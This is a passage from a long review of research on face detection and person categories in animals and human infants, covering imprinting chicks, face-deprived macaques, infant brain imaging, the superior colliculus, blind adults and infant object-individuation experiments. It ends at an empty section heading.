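Vallortigara and colleagues explain imprinting with two systems. One directs the young bird's attention to roughly the right kind of object, and the other learns the features of that particular object. Morton and Johnson's CONSPEC and CONLERN follow the same scheme, and the work on chicks helped to inspire research on faces in human infants. In a nest, the bias can be crude, because a hatchling is far more likely to meet its mother than a cat. Lorenz's goslings hatched in an incubator without their mother, so they learned as usual but imprinted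 on him. In terms of the four claims, Lorenz was prominent to the goslings and they were strongly attached to him, but whatever category of "mother" they had formed had the wrong scope.

### Tortoises and eyes that frighten

Tortoises receive no parental care, so they should lack a preference for faces if it exists only to help the young find their parents. Sgadò and colleagues nevertheless list land tortoises, along with chicks and Japanese macaques, among the animals that show innate face preferences similar to those of human newborns. Lorenzi and Vallortigara say more cautiously that the tortoises seem able to distinguish face-like patterns early in life, and suggest that this may help them disperse soon after hatching.

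The tortoise result makes a purely social explanation unlikely, at least for animals in general. A hatchling that lives alone might still benefit from noticing other animals, to avoid predators or keep away from rivals. The preference may also be left over from a distant ancestor. Lorenzi and Vallortigara point out that if vertebrates inherited face detection from a common ancestor, reptiles should have it too. The tortoise result fits that prediction but does not prove common ancestry, because tortoises and chicks could have evolved the ability separately.

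Many animals treat a pair of eyes as a threat. Great tits, which eat insects, are as frightened by the eye-like spots on a butterfly's wings as by the eyes of a real owl. Young jewel fish start to avoid anything with two facing eyes after about thirty days, even the front of their parents. Chicks are drawn to faces just after hatching, but avoid staring eyes when they are a week old or more. Lorenzi and Vallortigara suggest that newly hatched chicks need to find a companion to imprint on, and that older ones need to stay with it and avoid everything else.

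An animal can detect faces without liking them, and its response to them can reverse with age. This matters for the claim that a learner would care about the category "human", because an inborn face detector would make people stand out without determining whether the learner approached them or fled.

Honeybees, by contrast, can learn the category of faces without an inborn bias that makes it prominent to them. According to Lorenzi and Vallortigara, bees can tell faces from other patterns by the arrangement of the parts, as vertebrates do, but only after training.

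### Monkeys with masked carers

Monkeys are much closer to humans, but two experiments on them seem to contradict each other. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) raised ten infant Japanese macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any face. Before they had seen a real face, the monkeys preferred photographs of human and monkey faces to photographs of objects, and they could tell individual faces of both species apart.

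Sugita then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. Soon afterwards the monkeys readily distinguished faces of the species they had seen, but had marked difficulty regaining the ability with the other species. Their initial interest seems to have covered at least two species, and experience then narrowed it. A macaque that first saw human faces specialised in them, so any evolved bias it had did not single out its own species.

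Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three rhesus macaques in a similar way and scanned their brains. Staff wore welders' masks whenever they fed, handled or played with the monkeys, which was several times a day. The monkeys had moving, fur-covered surrogate mothers and plenty of toys, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. They were lively and curious throughout, and later joined ordinary social groups without trouble, so general distress is an unlikely explanation for the results.

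The four normally reared monkeys all had clear face-selective regions by about 200 days of age. The deprived monkeys showed weak, inconsistent or no selectivity for faces in the scans. Their visual system had not failed generally, since they had normal maps of the visual field and regions that responded selectively to bodies and to scenes. Their hand-selective areas were, if anything, larger than those of the other monkeys, averaging 311 cubic millimetres of cortex against 202.

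Arcaro and colleagues let three monkeys raised without seeing faces and four raised normally look freely at photographs, and analysed the 19 photographs that showed both faces and hands prominently. All four normally reared monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The groups are small, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 35 ways to pick three monkeys out of seven, so if rearing made no difference, the probability that the three deprived monkeys would show the strongest interest in hands is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

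The monkeys' interest in hands is the most striking result of the experiment. They spent much of their early lives with people, and they learned to pick out hands, which people used to feed and play with them. This supports the idea that learners pick out whatever matters in their surroundings, but it also shows that changing those surroundings can change what they pick out.

### Reconciling the two studies

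Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces, but reviewers such as Sgadò and colleagues cite Sugita's monkeys as evidence of an innate response. The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain the different conclusions.

| | Sugita | Arcaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deprived monkeys | 10 Japanese macaques | 3 rhesus macaques |
| Age when first shown pictures of faces | 6 months or more | 3 months or more |
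| Main comparison | Faces with objects | Faces with hands |
| Looking | Longer at faces, though critics dispute the statistics | Longer at hands |
| Brain | Not scanned | No normal face-selective regions |

The most important issue is that the 2017 study compared faces with hands. The monkeys had been fed and comforted by hand every day, but had no such experience with faces. A mild inborn attraction to faces could easily be weaker than this strong learned interest in hands and still be enough to make a monkey look at a face rather than an unfamiliar object. Arcaro and colleagues infer that faces "must not be inherently interesting or visually salient", but comparing faces with hands cannot establish that.

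The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Arcaro and colleagues point out that Sugita's deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but that the difference was statistically significant only in his normally reared monkeys. They say the same about the ability to tell faces apart. If they are right, Sugita's evidence for an inborn preference is much weaker than his summary suggests, though the deprived monkeys may still have had one. With ten animals, a moderate preference could easily miss significance, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ.

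Even a clear ability to tell faces apart would not prove that monkeys have inborn knowledge of faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image-recognition network on pictures with all faces removed. The network showed no significant deficit in distinguishing faces, because it could apply what it had learned from other objects. A young monkey that had spent months looking at toys might do the same.

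Age is another possible explanation. Arcaro and colleagues avoided showing the deprived monkeys any faces before 90 days, to preserve the deprivation. In human babies, the tendency to follow faces declines within the first month or so, and a similar early bias in these monkeys could have disappeared before testing. Sgadò and colleagues cite a study of three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces that supports an early, coarse representation of faces. But if the bias fades when monkeys see no faces, Sugita's monkeys should have lost it too, since they were at least six months old. The age explanation therefore needs another cause for their preference for faces, such as a general liking for complex pictures.

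Sgadò and colleagues report that rhesus macaques strongly prefer faces of their own species by three months, while Japanese macaques raised without faces respond to human and monkey faces alike. Nobody has raised both species under the same conditions, so it is unknown how much the difference between species matters.

The brain scans and the looking tests measured different things. The normally reared monkeys began looking at faces months before their face-selective regions formed, so those regions cannot have caused the early looking. An animal could be born with a tendency to look at faces and still need to see faces for its cortex to specialise in them. Livingstone, the senior researcher on the 2017 study, accepted much of this in a later reply to critics. She and her colleagues supported the proposal that structures beneath the cortex drive early face looking, but rejected the idea of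 an actual face template.

Two readings fit both studies. On one, monkeys are born with a weak, broad attraction to face-like things, and experience then determines whether faces, hands or something else becomes important to them. On the other, they have no bias towards faces, only general preferences for features such as curves, contrast and movement, which Arcaro and colleagues think could be enough when combined with the rewards that faces bring. In that case Sugita's result reflects either those general preferences or chance. The two readings are hard to tell apart, for much the same reason that CONSPEC and a top-heavy bias are in newborns. Neither study supports the idea that macaques are born with a detailed picture of a macaque's face, and the scans are evidence against face-selective regions maturing normally in monkeys that have never seen faces.

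A better test would show deprived monkeys faces and equally complex objects in their first days of life, with no hands in the pictures. It would also need more than three animals.

### Seeing faces late

After the deprivation ended, the monkeys in the 2017 study lived among other monkeys and saw faces constantly. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, report that the deprived monkeys' face-selective regions still never became as strong as those of normally reared monkeys. They suggest that either there is a critical period for learning faces or the deprived monkeys' visual experience continued to differ from that of the others.

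In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) studied three such monkeys, which had first seen faces two, three and five years earlier. The two with less experience still preferred to look at hands, while the one with five years no longer did. In all three, neurons in the relevant part of the cortex responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers could not decode from these neurons which of 18 monkeys was in a picture, or whether its expression was threatening or neutral, though they could in normally reared monkeys. In a later abstract, Sharma and others emphasized recovery more, reporting that the deprived monkeys acquired some selectivity for faces, but they still described lasting deficits.

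This is harder to reconcile with Sugita's monkeys, which could tell faces apart before they had seen any and kept that ability for the species they were then shown. But Sugita tested behaviour, and the monkeys may have used neurons elsewhere in the brain. Either way, late experience can change where a monkey looks without producing a normal system for recognising faces, so a bias that directs attention to faces early would be useful even to an animal that could learn about them at any age.

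### From chicks and monkeys to babies

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor almost 300 million years ago. A chick has to find and follow its mother within hours, whereas a human newborn cannot move around and depends on others to come to it. Chicks and newborns may have inherited their similar preferences from that ancestor, in which case the chick evidence bears directly on humans. If the two lineages evolved these preferences separately, the chick evidence shows only that an unlearned preference of this kind is possible and useful.

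Species also differ in detail. Vallortigara reports that human newborns prefer an object that speeds up and then slows down to one that moves steadily, but show no preference for an object that does the reverse. A reaching hand speeds up and slows down in this way, and he cannot rule out that babies learn the pattern from their own movements in the womb. Older infants expect animals to have insides and look longer when one turns out to be hollow, whereas inexperienced chicks prefer hollow objects. Even among closely related paper wasps, one species has specialised abilities for learning the faces of its own kind, while another with plainer faces does not.

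Macaques are a better guide to the human cortex, but the deprived monkeys' upbringing was unusual in more ways than the lack of faces. Humans raised them, and hands took on much of the importance that faces normally have. The experiments show how monkeys develop under these conditions, but they cannot show how much an ordinary human baby relies on an inborn bias. A baby sees faces from its first minutes, so learning and the bias both draw its attention to them.

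## Brain measurements in infants, monkeys and blind adults

Brain measurements can sometimes detect distinctions that looking time misses. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. It is hard to use with babies because they have to stay awake and almost motionless in a loud scanner, but several laboratories have found ways to do it over the past decade.

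### Cats, towels and rubber ducks

O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned babies at about two months old and invited them back at nine months. After discarding scans with too much movement, they had data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds, far more than most infant studies have, and from 17 adults for comparison.

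The babies saw pictures from 12 categories: cats, birds, crabs, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishes, food, towels, trees, fences, supermarket shelves and shopping trolleys. Each category had three pictures, which grew larger on the screen to hold the babies' attention. The researchers left out faces because humans probably have specialised mechanisms for them and earlier studies had found face responses in infants.

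O'Doherty and colleagues tested which pictures produce similar patterns of activity across many voxels. Suppose that in four voxels a picture of a cat produces strong, weak, strong and weak activity, a squirrel produces nearly the same pattern, and a towel produces the reverse. The cat's pattern then correlates positively with the squirrel's and negatively with the towel's. Repeating this for every pair of the 36 pictures gives a table of similarities. The researchers always compared one baby's responses with another's, so the table mostly reflects what the babies had in common.

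They then built an ideal table for each hypothesis about how the brain might sort the pictures. In the ideal table for animacy, any two animals are alike, and an animal and an object are unlike. The score for the hypothesis is the correlation between the ideal table and the real one, after removing whatever the pictures' size, colour, elongation and compactness could explain. A score of 0 means no match and 1 a perfect match. These are the scores for ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things:

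| Distinction | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate and inanimate | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| Large and small objects | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |

Two-month-olds therefore already separate animals from objects to some extent, although infants in looking-time studies do not show this distinction until about ten months. The two-month-olds' brain responses to different pictures from the same category also grouped together.

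Younger babies move more in the scanner, which makes the data noisier and lowers correlations, so some of the rise between two and nine months could come from better measurement. The main findings held in a smaller sample with age groups matched for movement. But the scores describe groups, and the method provided little information about individuals. Among 38 infants with enough data at both ages, a baby's responses at two months were no more similar to its own at nine months than to another baby's.

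At every age, responses to the rubber ducks fell among the responses to animals, so the researchers classed the ducks as animate. The category in the babies' brains was therefore closer to "things that look like animals" than to "living things". Even with size, colour, elongation and compactness taken out, animals share many visual features, such as eyes and rounded outlines, and this resemblance may explain much of the grouping. The study is evidence that a broad, animal-like category is prominent very early, but none of the pictures included a person, so it cannot show whether infants' brains separate people from other animals.

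The results also count against the idea that the visual system builds up categories one stage at a time, from simple features to complex ones. Ventral areas already showed category structure, but a region on the outer side of the brain that responds to objects in adults and comes earlier in visual processing showed none at two or nine months.

### Comparing infants with neural networks

O'Doherty and colleagues also put the 36 pictures through AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and built the same kind of similarity table from the activity in each layer. They used an untrained version with random connection strengths, one trained to name objects from labelled photographs, and one trained without labels, through self-supervised learning.

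The network trained with labels matched the brain responses better than the untrained one at every age, including two months. The untrained network still somewhat resembled the babies' responses, and in early visual cortex, where the brain first processes what the eyes see, it matched infants better than adults. Self-supervised training, which uses no labels, gave similar results, which matters because babies have no labels. Some layers of the self-supervised network matched infants' ventral cortex better than adults'. At every age, responses in ventral cortex most resembled those in the networks' deep layers, which represent complex features useful for telling objects apart.

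A system with no inborn interest in animals can therefore learn features much like those in a two-month-old's brain. This supports the claim that broad visual categories are learnable, but it does not show that the babies learned them, because evolution could have built in the same features.

### Why two months is too late to tell

A baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had nearly 500 hours of experience by two months. Newborns can learn to recognise their mother's face within days, so this is plenty of time to learn that animals and furniture look different. But two-month-olds see fine detail and colour poorly, so O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that the categories come entirely from experience. They suggest that evolution has adapted the brain to identify categories in general and that experience fills in the details, but they call the question open.

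The growth between two and nine months does not settle the matter either, since maturation and learning could both produce it.

Of the 130 two-month-olds in the study, 29 were born early. The researchers counted age from the due date, so these babies had more visual experience than full-term babies of the same corrected age. The data may therefore already allow a test of whether the categories depend on visual experience. If they do, the premature babies should be ahead. O'Doherty and colleagues combined the two groups but plan to compare them later. Premature babies also differ in their medical history, so even a clear difference might have another cause.

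### Infant responses to faces

Saxe and Kosakowski (2025) review research on faces, concentrating on three parts of the cortex that respond strongly to faces in adults, each for a different reason. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, processes the features that identify a face. Part of the superior temporal sulcus, along the side, responds to moving faces and to voices. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front, responds to people who matter personally, and also to stories and cartoons with social content.

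Saxe and Kosakowski argue that all three regions become active early and together. An older view is that they develop slowly from back to front, so that babies learn what faces look like long before they learn what faces mean. Some of Saxe and Kosakowski's evidence comes from functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. In four-month-olds, the side and front regions responded more when a face turned to look at the baby than when it turned away. In another study of infants between four and nine months old, the side region responded more to baby talk than to adult speech, whoever was speaking, and the front region responded more when the speaker was the baby's own mother. This method cannot measure the fusiform face area, which lies too deep.

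The evidence for that region comes from fMRI. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, showed babies aged two to nine months short films of children's faces, children's hands and feet, moving toys and landscapes. They used some of each baby's data to find the voxels that responded most to faces and tested those voxels on the rest, so that they would not mistake a chance peak for a real preference. They had 65 usable scanning sessions, but only 37, from 33 babies, had enough data for this test.

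All three regions responded more to faces than to anything else, even in babies between two and five months old. A fourth region further back, which seems to process parts of faces, did not show this preference in that younger group. If the regions developed in a simple back-to-front sequence, it would have shown the preference first.

I would be cautious about the claim that the regions develop at the same rate. Selectivity for faces rose with age in all three, though none of the increases was statistically significant (p-values between 0.09 and 0.25). With so few babies, a gradual rise over the year remains quite possible. Saxe and Kosakowski also leave open how much learning and maturation each contribute.

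### Later dates from EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, gives a later date. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) tested 45 infants between 3 and 15 months old. They showed the infants grey pictures of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars at a rate of about 4.3 a second. Every fifth picture came from one target category, so that category appeared about 0.86 times a second. When faces are the target, a brain that responds differently to faces will show a rhythm at 0.86 cycles a second, in addition to the faster rhythm that appears even if it treats all the pictures alike.

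Three- to four-month-olds, the youngest group, showed the fast rhythm clearly but no reliable extra rhythm for faces. The extra rhythm for faces appeared at four to six months, and responses to limbs, corridors and characters followed at six to eight months. Cars produced no reliable extra rhythm in the older groups, though a pattern distinct to cars emerged by 12 to 15 months. In a separate test, a computer program classified which of the five categories an infant was seeing from the infant's brain activity. It correctly identified faces in 64% of four- to six-month-olds and 93% of six- to eight-month-olds, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

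Yan and colleagues take this sequence as evidence that infants learn the categories. It fits that view, but maturation could produce the same sequence.

The fMRI and EEG studies disagree about whether infants show face responses at three to four months. Yan and colleagues doubt that their EEG method was too insensitive, because it detected the youngest infants' general response to the pictures and found face responses in older infants with the same amount of data. They point to differences in what the infants saw. The fMRI study used colourful moving faces on a black background, while theirs used still grey pictures on textured backgrounds, matched for several simple properties. O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that scalp recordings may mainly reflect areas on the outer side of the brain, which develop more slowly. But the superior temporal sulcus is also on the side, and it responded to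 faces early in the fMRI study, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### Faces or simple image features

The difference in pictures raises the possibility that early face responses in the cortex are responses to simpler features. A child's face on a black background is round, has dark features towards the top and moves in a distinctive way. The films of hands and feet controlled for skin and for human movement in general, but hands and feet are not round and have no eyes.

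Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, repeatedly scanned four infant macaques that lived with their mothers and saw faces all the time. At about one month, when only films would hold the monkeys' attention, the areas that later became face-selective already responded more to films of monkeys grooming each other than to films of traffic or nature. Clear face-selective regions had formed by about 200 days, and they then stayed in the same places.

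The researchers then showed the same grooming films with the faces blurred into coarse blocks. In the three young monkeys they compared, the response was not significantly weaker, so the response at one month may have been to bodies, movement or rounded shapes. In older monkeys, the faces did make a clear difference. The regions became selective mainly because their response to other things declined.

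Livingstone and colleagues call the early arrangement a "proto-organization" and think it is probably innate. The cortex seems to start with a rough layout, and experience then makes parts of it specialise in faces. Three monkeys are too few to rule out a weak early response to faces, and other researchers had recorded face-selective neurons in monkeys as young as 39 days. Still, the human infant studies would be more convincing if they had included a similar test with blurred faces.

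### A fast route through the midbrain

Newborns turn towards face-like patterns before any of these cortical regions have specialised, so Morton and Johnson placed CONSPEC beneath the cortex. Livingstone and colleagues looked for face preferences in two subcortical structures, the pulvinar and the amygdala, and found none at any age. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, is a more promising candidate for CONSPEC's location.

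Several recordings from monkeys support it. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, found 216 neurons in the superior colliculus that responded to pictures. These neurons responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, tested 146 neurons with line drawings. The neurons responded more strongly when the features were arranged as in a face than when they were scrambled, whether the face was upright or upside down, light or dark.

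Le and colleagues interpret this as evidence for a broad inborn template. But human newborns are sensitive to whether a face is upright, and their preference for face-like patterns disappears when the contrast is reversed, so a template that ignores orientation and contrast would not explain their behaviour. The two monkeys were also adults that had seen faces for years, and the researchers had trained them to tell these drawings apart.

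The most careful study is *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023, later published in *Neuron*), which recorded from 222 neurons in the superior colliculus of two adult macaques. The monkeys looked straight ahead while pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects appeared to one side. There were 30 pictures in each category, matched for contrast, size and amount of fine and coarse detail. A preference for faces appeared within 50 milliseconds, whereas the face regions in the cortex usually respond at 80 to 100 milliseconds. By 60 milliseconds about half of the neurons distinguished between categories, and almost all of those preferred faces.

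The superior colliculus receives signals both directly from the eye and through the visual cortex. To find out which route its preference for faces depends on, Yu and colleagues injected a drug that temporarily silenced part of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. Nearly all the visual responses of 114 neurons in the colliculus disappeared, including the preference for faces, which suggests that the preference doesn't come straight from the eye.

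The experiment does not show exactly where the preference arises, because every visual response disappeared and the neurons may need input from the cortex to fire at all. A computer model makes early visual cortex a plausible source. The model contained only filters that detect edges of different sizes and orientations, much as cells in early visual cortex do, and a simple classifier using their output could tell faces from other objects about 80% of the time. A similar model of the relay did much worse.

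This undermines the idea of a self-contained face detector that works without the cortex, at least in adult monkeys. It is weaker evidence about newborns, whose direct route from the eye might work differently. The detector could also be inborn and still use early visual cortex, which was the most mature of the visual areas that O'Doherty and colleagues examined in two-month-olds. Evolution might then supply only the right connection strengths between general-purpose edge detectors and the midbrain.

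Generic edge filters carry enough information to find faces, so even a learner without such wiring could learn to find them from very simple features. But the classifier in the model succeeded because the researchers had trained it on examples already sorted into faces and other things. The filters alone would not make a system look for faces, so the model does not support the claim that faces would be prominent to such a learner.

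Krauzlis, the senior researcher, said in an NIH news release (2024) that he believes this circuit may drive the development of the brain's more advanced face recognition. That would fit Morton and Johnson's proposal that an early bias toward faces provides the input for later learning. Testing his idea would require recording from the superior colliculus in newborn monkeys.

The circuit may also help monkeys detect threats. In *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) report one group of neurons with an early preference for threatening expressions and another with a later preference for fearful ones.

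### Face areas in people born blind

People blind from birth have never seen a face, so their brains can show whether a face region needs visual experience. Van den Hurk, Van Baelen and Op de Beeck (2017), in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex*, played 14 of them natural sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Twenty sighted people heard the sounds and also saw pictures. The two groups had very similar layouts of responses in ventral visual cortex. Sounds produced more selective responses there in blind people than in sighted people, though these were weaker than sighted people's responses to pictures.

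In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* (2020), Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues scanned 15 blind and 15 sighted people as they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects on a turntable, according to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*. In the blind participants, faces produced a selective response in the lateral fusiform gyrus, which contains the face area in sighted people.

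These results count against explanations that rely only on vision. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* describes one such explanation, in which parts of the cortex initially respond most to curved shapes or to whatever is at the centre of gaze, and come to respond to faces because faces are curved and people look straight at them. Someone born blind never has the visual experience this explanation requires. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections with other parts of the brain help determine where face responses develop. Kanwisher, the senior researcher, told MIT News that visual input probably still plays a role in sighted people.

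Blind adults still have some experience of faces, because they have listened to people for decades and can touch their own faces and those of their families. The fusiform gyrus can also change with training in adulthood. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, taught people born blind to recognise faces from sounds that a device generates from images. After training, it responded more to the trained faces than to other things presented in the same way.

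The region may not specialise in faces in blind people. According to the abstract of a talk, *Visual experience is necessary for dissociation of responses to faces versus language*, the parts of the cortex that responded to faces by touch in blind people also responded to Braille and spoken words. In sighted people, the face-responsive parts did not respond more to words than to control stimuli. If that holds up, blind people's brains respond to faces in roughly the usual place, but that place is not reserved for faces. The researchers conclude that the response to touched faces does not require vision, but that separating faces from language does.

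The macaques in the previous section could see but did not develop normal face-selective regions when their carers wore masks. Arcaro and Livingstone argue that this result and the results from blind participants, though they also seem to conflict, both fit a brain with a general-purpose layout that organises itself around whatever it encounters. Blind people learn about faces through touch and about people through their voices, and no visual input competes for the same cortex. The macaques had plenty to look at, and their hand-selective regions grew large. The region's inborn connections may also tie it to parts of the brain that handle social information, so that it tends to respond to whatever carries information about other individuals. Such connections would be a prior in favour of social partners, without a description of what a human looks like.

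## When infants group people together as a kind

Infants who favour social partners still have to work out what counts as one. If they have a category of people, they should treat its members alike and everything else differently, so researchers show them several people and then something that resembles a person in some ways. These experiments help show what infants include in the category, since a baby can be fascinated by people without drawing the boundary where adults draw it.

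### A category of people that admits cats

The best-known result comes from Quinn and Eimas (1998), who showed three- to four-month-olds pictures from one category, then two new pictures, one from that category and one from another. Infants who have formed a category usually look longer at the picture from outside it. After seeing cats, the infants looked longer at a new human than at a new cat, but after seeing humans, they did not look longer at a new cat than at a new human. Their category of cats excluded people, but their category of people seemed to include cats.

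The usual explanation is experience. By three months, a baby has spent hundreds of hours with people and very little time with cats. It compares any new creature with the many people it remembers, and a cat is similar enough to fit because it also has a head, a body and limbs. The baby has few or no remembered cats to compare with, so it forms a narrow category of cats from the few pictures it has just seen.

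Adults recognise things they know well, especially faces, by the arrangement of the whole, which is hard to take in upside down. So if infants are experts on people, turning the pictures upside down should affect their category of people most. Quinn, Lee and colleagues (2007) tested this with three- to four-month-olds in *In support of an expert-novice difference in the representation of humans*. Infants who had seen upside-down people no longer extended the category to cats, while inversion made no difference to infants who had seen cats.

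Infants also form lopsided categories for animals they know equally little about, which suggests a simpler explanation. *A connectionist account of asymmetric category learning in early infancy* describes a small neural network that produced the same kind of asymmetry from the features of the animals in the pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cats' noses are 2 to 4 centimetres long and the dogs' are 1 to 12. A new cat always falls within the range for dogs, but most dogs fall outside the range for cats. A learner that only tracks these ranges will accept cats as dogs but reject most dogs as cats. The network predicted that the asymmetry would persist even if infants saw members of both categories during the first phase, and an experiment with three- to four-month-olds confirmed this.

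The 2007 result favours the account based on expertise. People in photographs may vary more than cats do, because of their clothes and hair, but inverting the pictures doesn't change how much their features vary, so this variation doesn't explain why the asymmetry changes with inversion.

Infants could also produce these results without forming a category, simply by preferring to look at people. After a series of humans, novelty would draw them to the cat and their preference would draw them to the human, so the two could cancel out. After a series of cats, both would draw them to the human. Infants might not have this preference for upside-down people, in which case novelty would decide where they looked. Infants do prefer to look at people at about this age. *Infants' knowledge of their own species* (Heron-Delaney, Wirth and Pascalis, 2011) found that infants of three and a half months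 looked more at humans than at a gorilla or a monkey. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure how much infants prefer humans to cats before they have seen either series.

### Broad at two months, sharper at nine

Categories may be even broader at two months. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* (2020) describes a study by Quinn and Johnson in which two-month-olds, after seeing a series of cats, showed no reliable preference for a rabbit, an elephant or a dog over a new cat. Other two-month-olds, after seeing a variety of mammals, distinguished a new mammal from furniture. The result with cats is a null result, but the result with mammals fits the scans by O'Doherty and colleagues, in which two-month-olds' brain activity differed between animals and objects.

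By nine months, infants distinguish humans even from apes. *Rapid Categorization of Human and Ape Faces in 9-Month-Old Infants* (2017) reports two EEG experiments in which infants saw a rapid stream of faces from one species with occasional faces from the other. Infants' brains distinguished the species in less than 170 milliseconds, which allows only one glance at each picture. They responded more strongly to an ape among humans than to a human among apes. The researchers suspected that the ape pictures, which varied more in brightness and size, had made the occasional human face harder to notice, but the difference remained when they matched the pictures and tested new infants.

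The three-month-old pattern would suggest the opposite, since an ape among humans should stand out less if infants' category of humans still readily included animals. The EEG experiments measured responses to faces alone, while the earlier work used pictures of whole people and cats, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, a category of humans that becomes more exclusive between three and nine months would explain both results.

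### Counting a person and a ball

A stricter test is whether infants use a category to keep track of what exists. In *Infants' metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) placed infants in front of a small stage with a screen. A toy duck, for example, came out from one side of the screen and went back, and then a ball did the same on the other side. Adults conclude that there are two toys, because a duck does not turn into a ball. The experimenters then removed the screen to show either two toys or only one.

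Infants generally look longer at two objects than at one, so those who expected two toys should look longer than usual at a single toy. Ten-month-olds showed no sign of expecting two toys, while 12-month-olds did. The younger infants succeeded if they had seen both toys at once, so they could use the toys' locations, but not their appearance, to tell that there were two. Fei Xu and colleagues (2004) list several replications of the failure at nine or ten months.

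Younger infants can see the difference between a duck and a ball. Lin and colleagues (2024) describe infants who notice when a large ball passes behind a narrow screen and comes out small. They add that infants may know a feature matters in such an event and still fail to use it to count objects. Xu and Carey concluded that infants under a year have the general concept "object" but lack more specific "sortals", concepts that determine what counts as one thing and whether it is the same thing later.

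Bonatti, Frot and colleagues (2002), in *The Human First Hypothesis*, argued that infants have at least one specific sortal, "human", by ten months. In their version of the test, ten-month-olds correctly expected two objects after seeing a humanlike object and a non-humanlike one, including when the second was doglike. They did not expect two when both objects were humanlike, even though the dolls differed in material, skin colour, hair and clothes (Pickron and Cheries, 2019, *Infants' Individuation of Faces by Gender*). Bonatti and colleagues concluded that infants use "human" to count things before they use finer distinctions, such as those between individual people.

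Signs of this appear even earlier. Kibbe and Leslie (2019), in *Conceptually Rich, Perceptually Sparse*, hid a humanlike doll and a ball in two places, one after the other. They then revealed either the first object or an unexpected one in its place. Six-month-olds, who often forget features such as a hidden object's shape, remembered the first object's category.

### People, faces or agents

Infants in these experiments may not be using the category "human". The researchers who proposed the human-first hypothesis later repeated the test with puppets that were identical except for their heads. Infants of 10 and 12 months expected two puppets if one head was upright and the other upside down, but not if both were upright. An upside-down person is still a person, so infants seem to have been sorting by whether they saw an upright face.

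The result is not strong. The researchers analysed 72 infants and excluded 104 others, 37 of them because they had looked longer at one puppet than at two in the opening trials. Excluding those 37 exaggerates the remaining infants' opening preference for two puppets, so the preference would tend to shrink later by chance alone. On a logarithmic scale, it fell to about a fifth of its original size when the heads had different orientations and to about three fifths when both were upright. Chance shrinkage should affect both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them, but that difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.039).

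Surian and Caldi (2010), in *Infants' individuation of agents and inert objects*, suggest a broader category than "human". Ten-month-olds who saw an inert object and a self-moving one that changed shape as it moved correctly expected two objects. They did not show this expectation when they saw two different self-moving objects. Infants may therefore tell objects apart by whether they are agents, with humans as the most familiar example. But this cannot explain why infants in the 2002 experiments distinguished a humanlike object from a doglike one, since both look like agents. Infants may distinguish both agents from inert objects and humans from other agents, or the dog and the human doll may simply have looked very different.

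In *Why Not Just Features?*, Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020) doubt that infants in these experiments are counting or applying concepts. On their view, infants learn which patterns of features tend to follow which, and look longer when a familiar regularity breaks. They point out that image-recognition networks can locate and label things in a picture by combining features, without keeping a separate record for each object. An infant who has never seen a face turn into a ball could be surprised that the face is missing without thinking there were two things. The same idea may explain why infants fail with two humanlike dolls, since babies regularly see one person's appearance change when their parents put on hats, tie back their hair or change clothes.

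Bonatti and colleagues reject explanations of their results by general-purpose mechanisms, but they were responding to other proposals. A learner that tracks familiar changes is harder to rule out. It would expect a person to stay a person because people always have. The inverted-face result is awkward for this explanation, though, because babies lying on their backs see faces turn upside down as adults lean over them from every side. The learner would also need to treat an inverted face as a different pattern from an upright one.

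A related dispute concerns whether infants regard people as objects at all. An experiment by Kuhlmeier and colleagues (2004) suggested that five-month-olds do not expect people to follow continuous paths as objects do. Saxe and colleagues replied, in *Five month old infants know humans are solid like inanimate objects*, that babies are used to seeing people reappear in unexpected places, because people often leave by one door and come back by another. Solidity is a better test because babies have never seen a person pass through a solid object. Saxe and colleagues tested 34 five-month-olds and concluded that they do expect people to be solid. Infants may therefore regard people as a special kind of object, as adults do.

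### Tuning to the people around them

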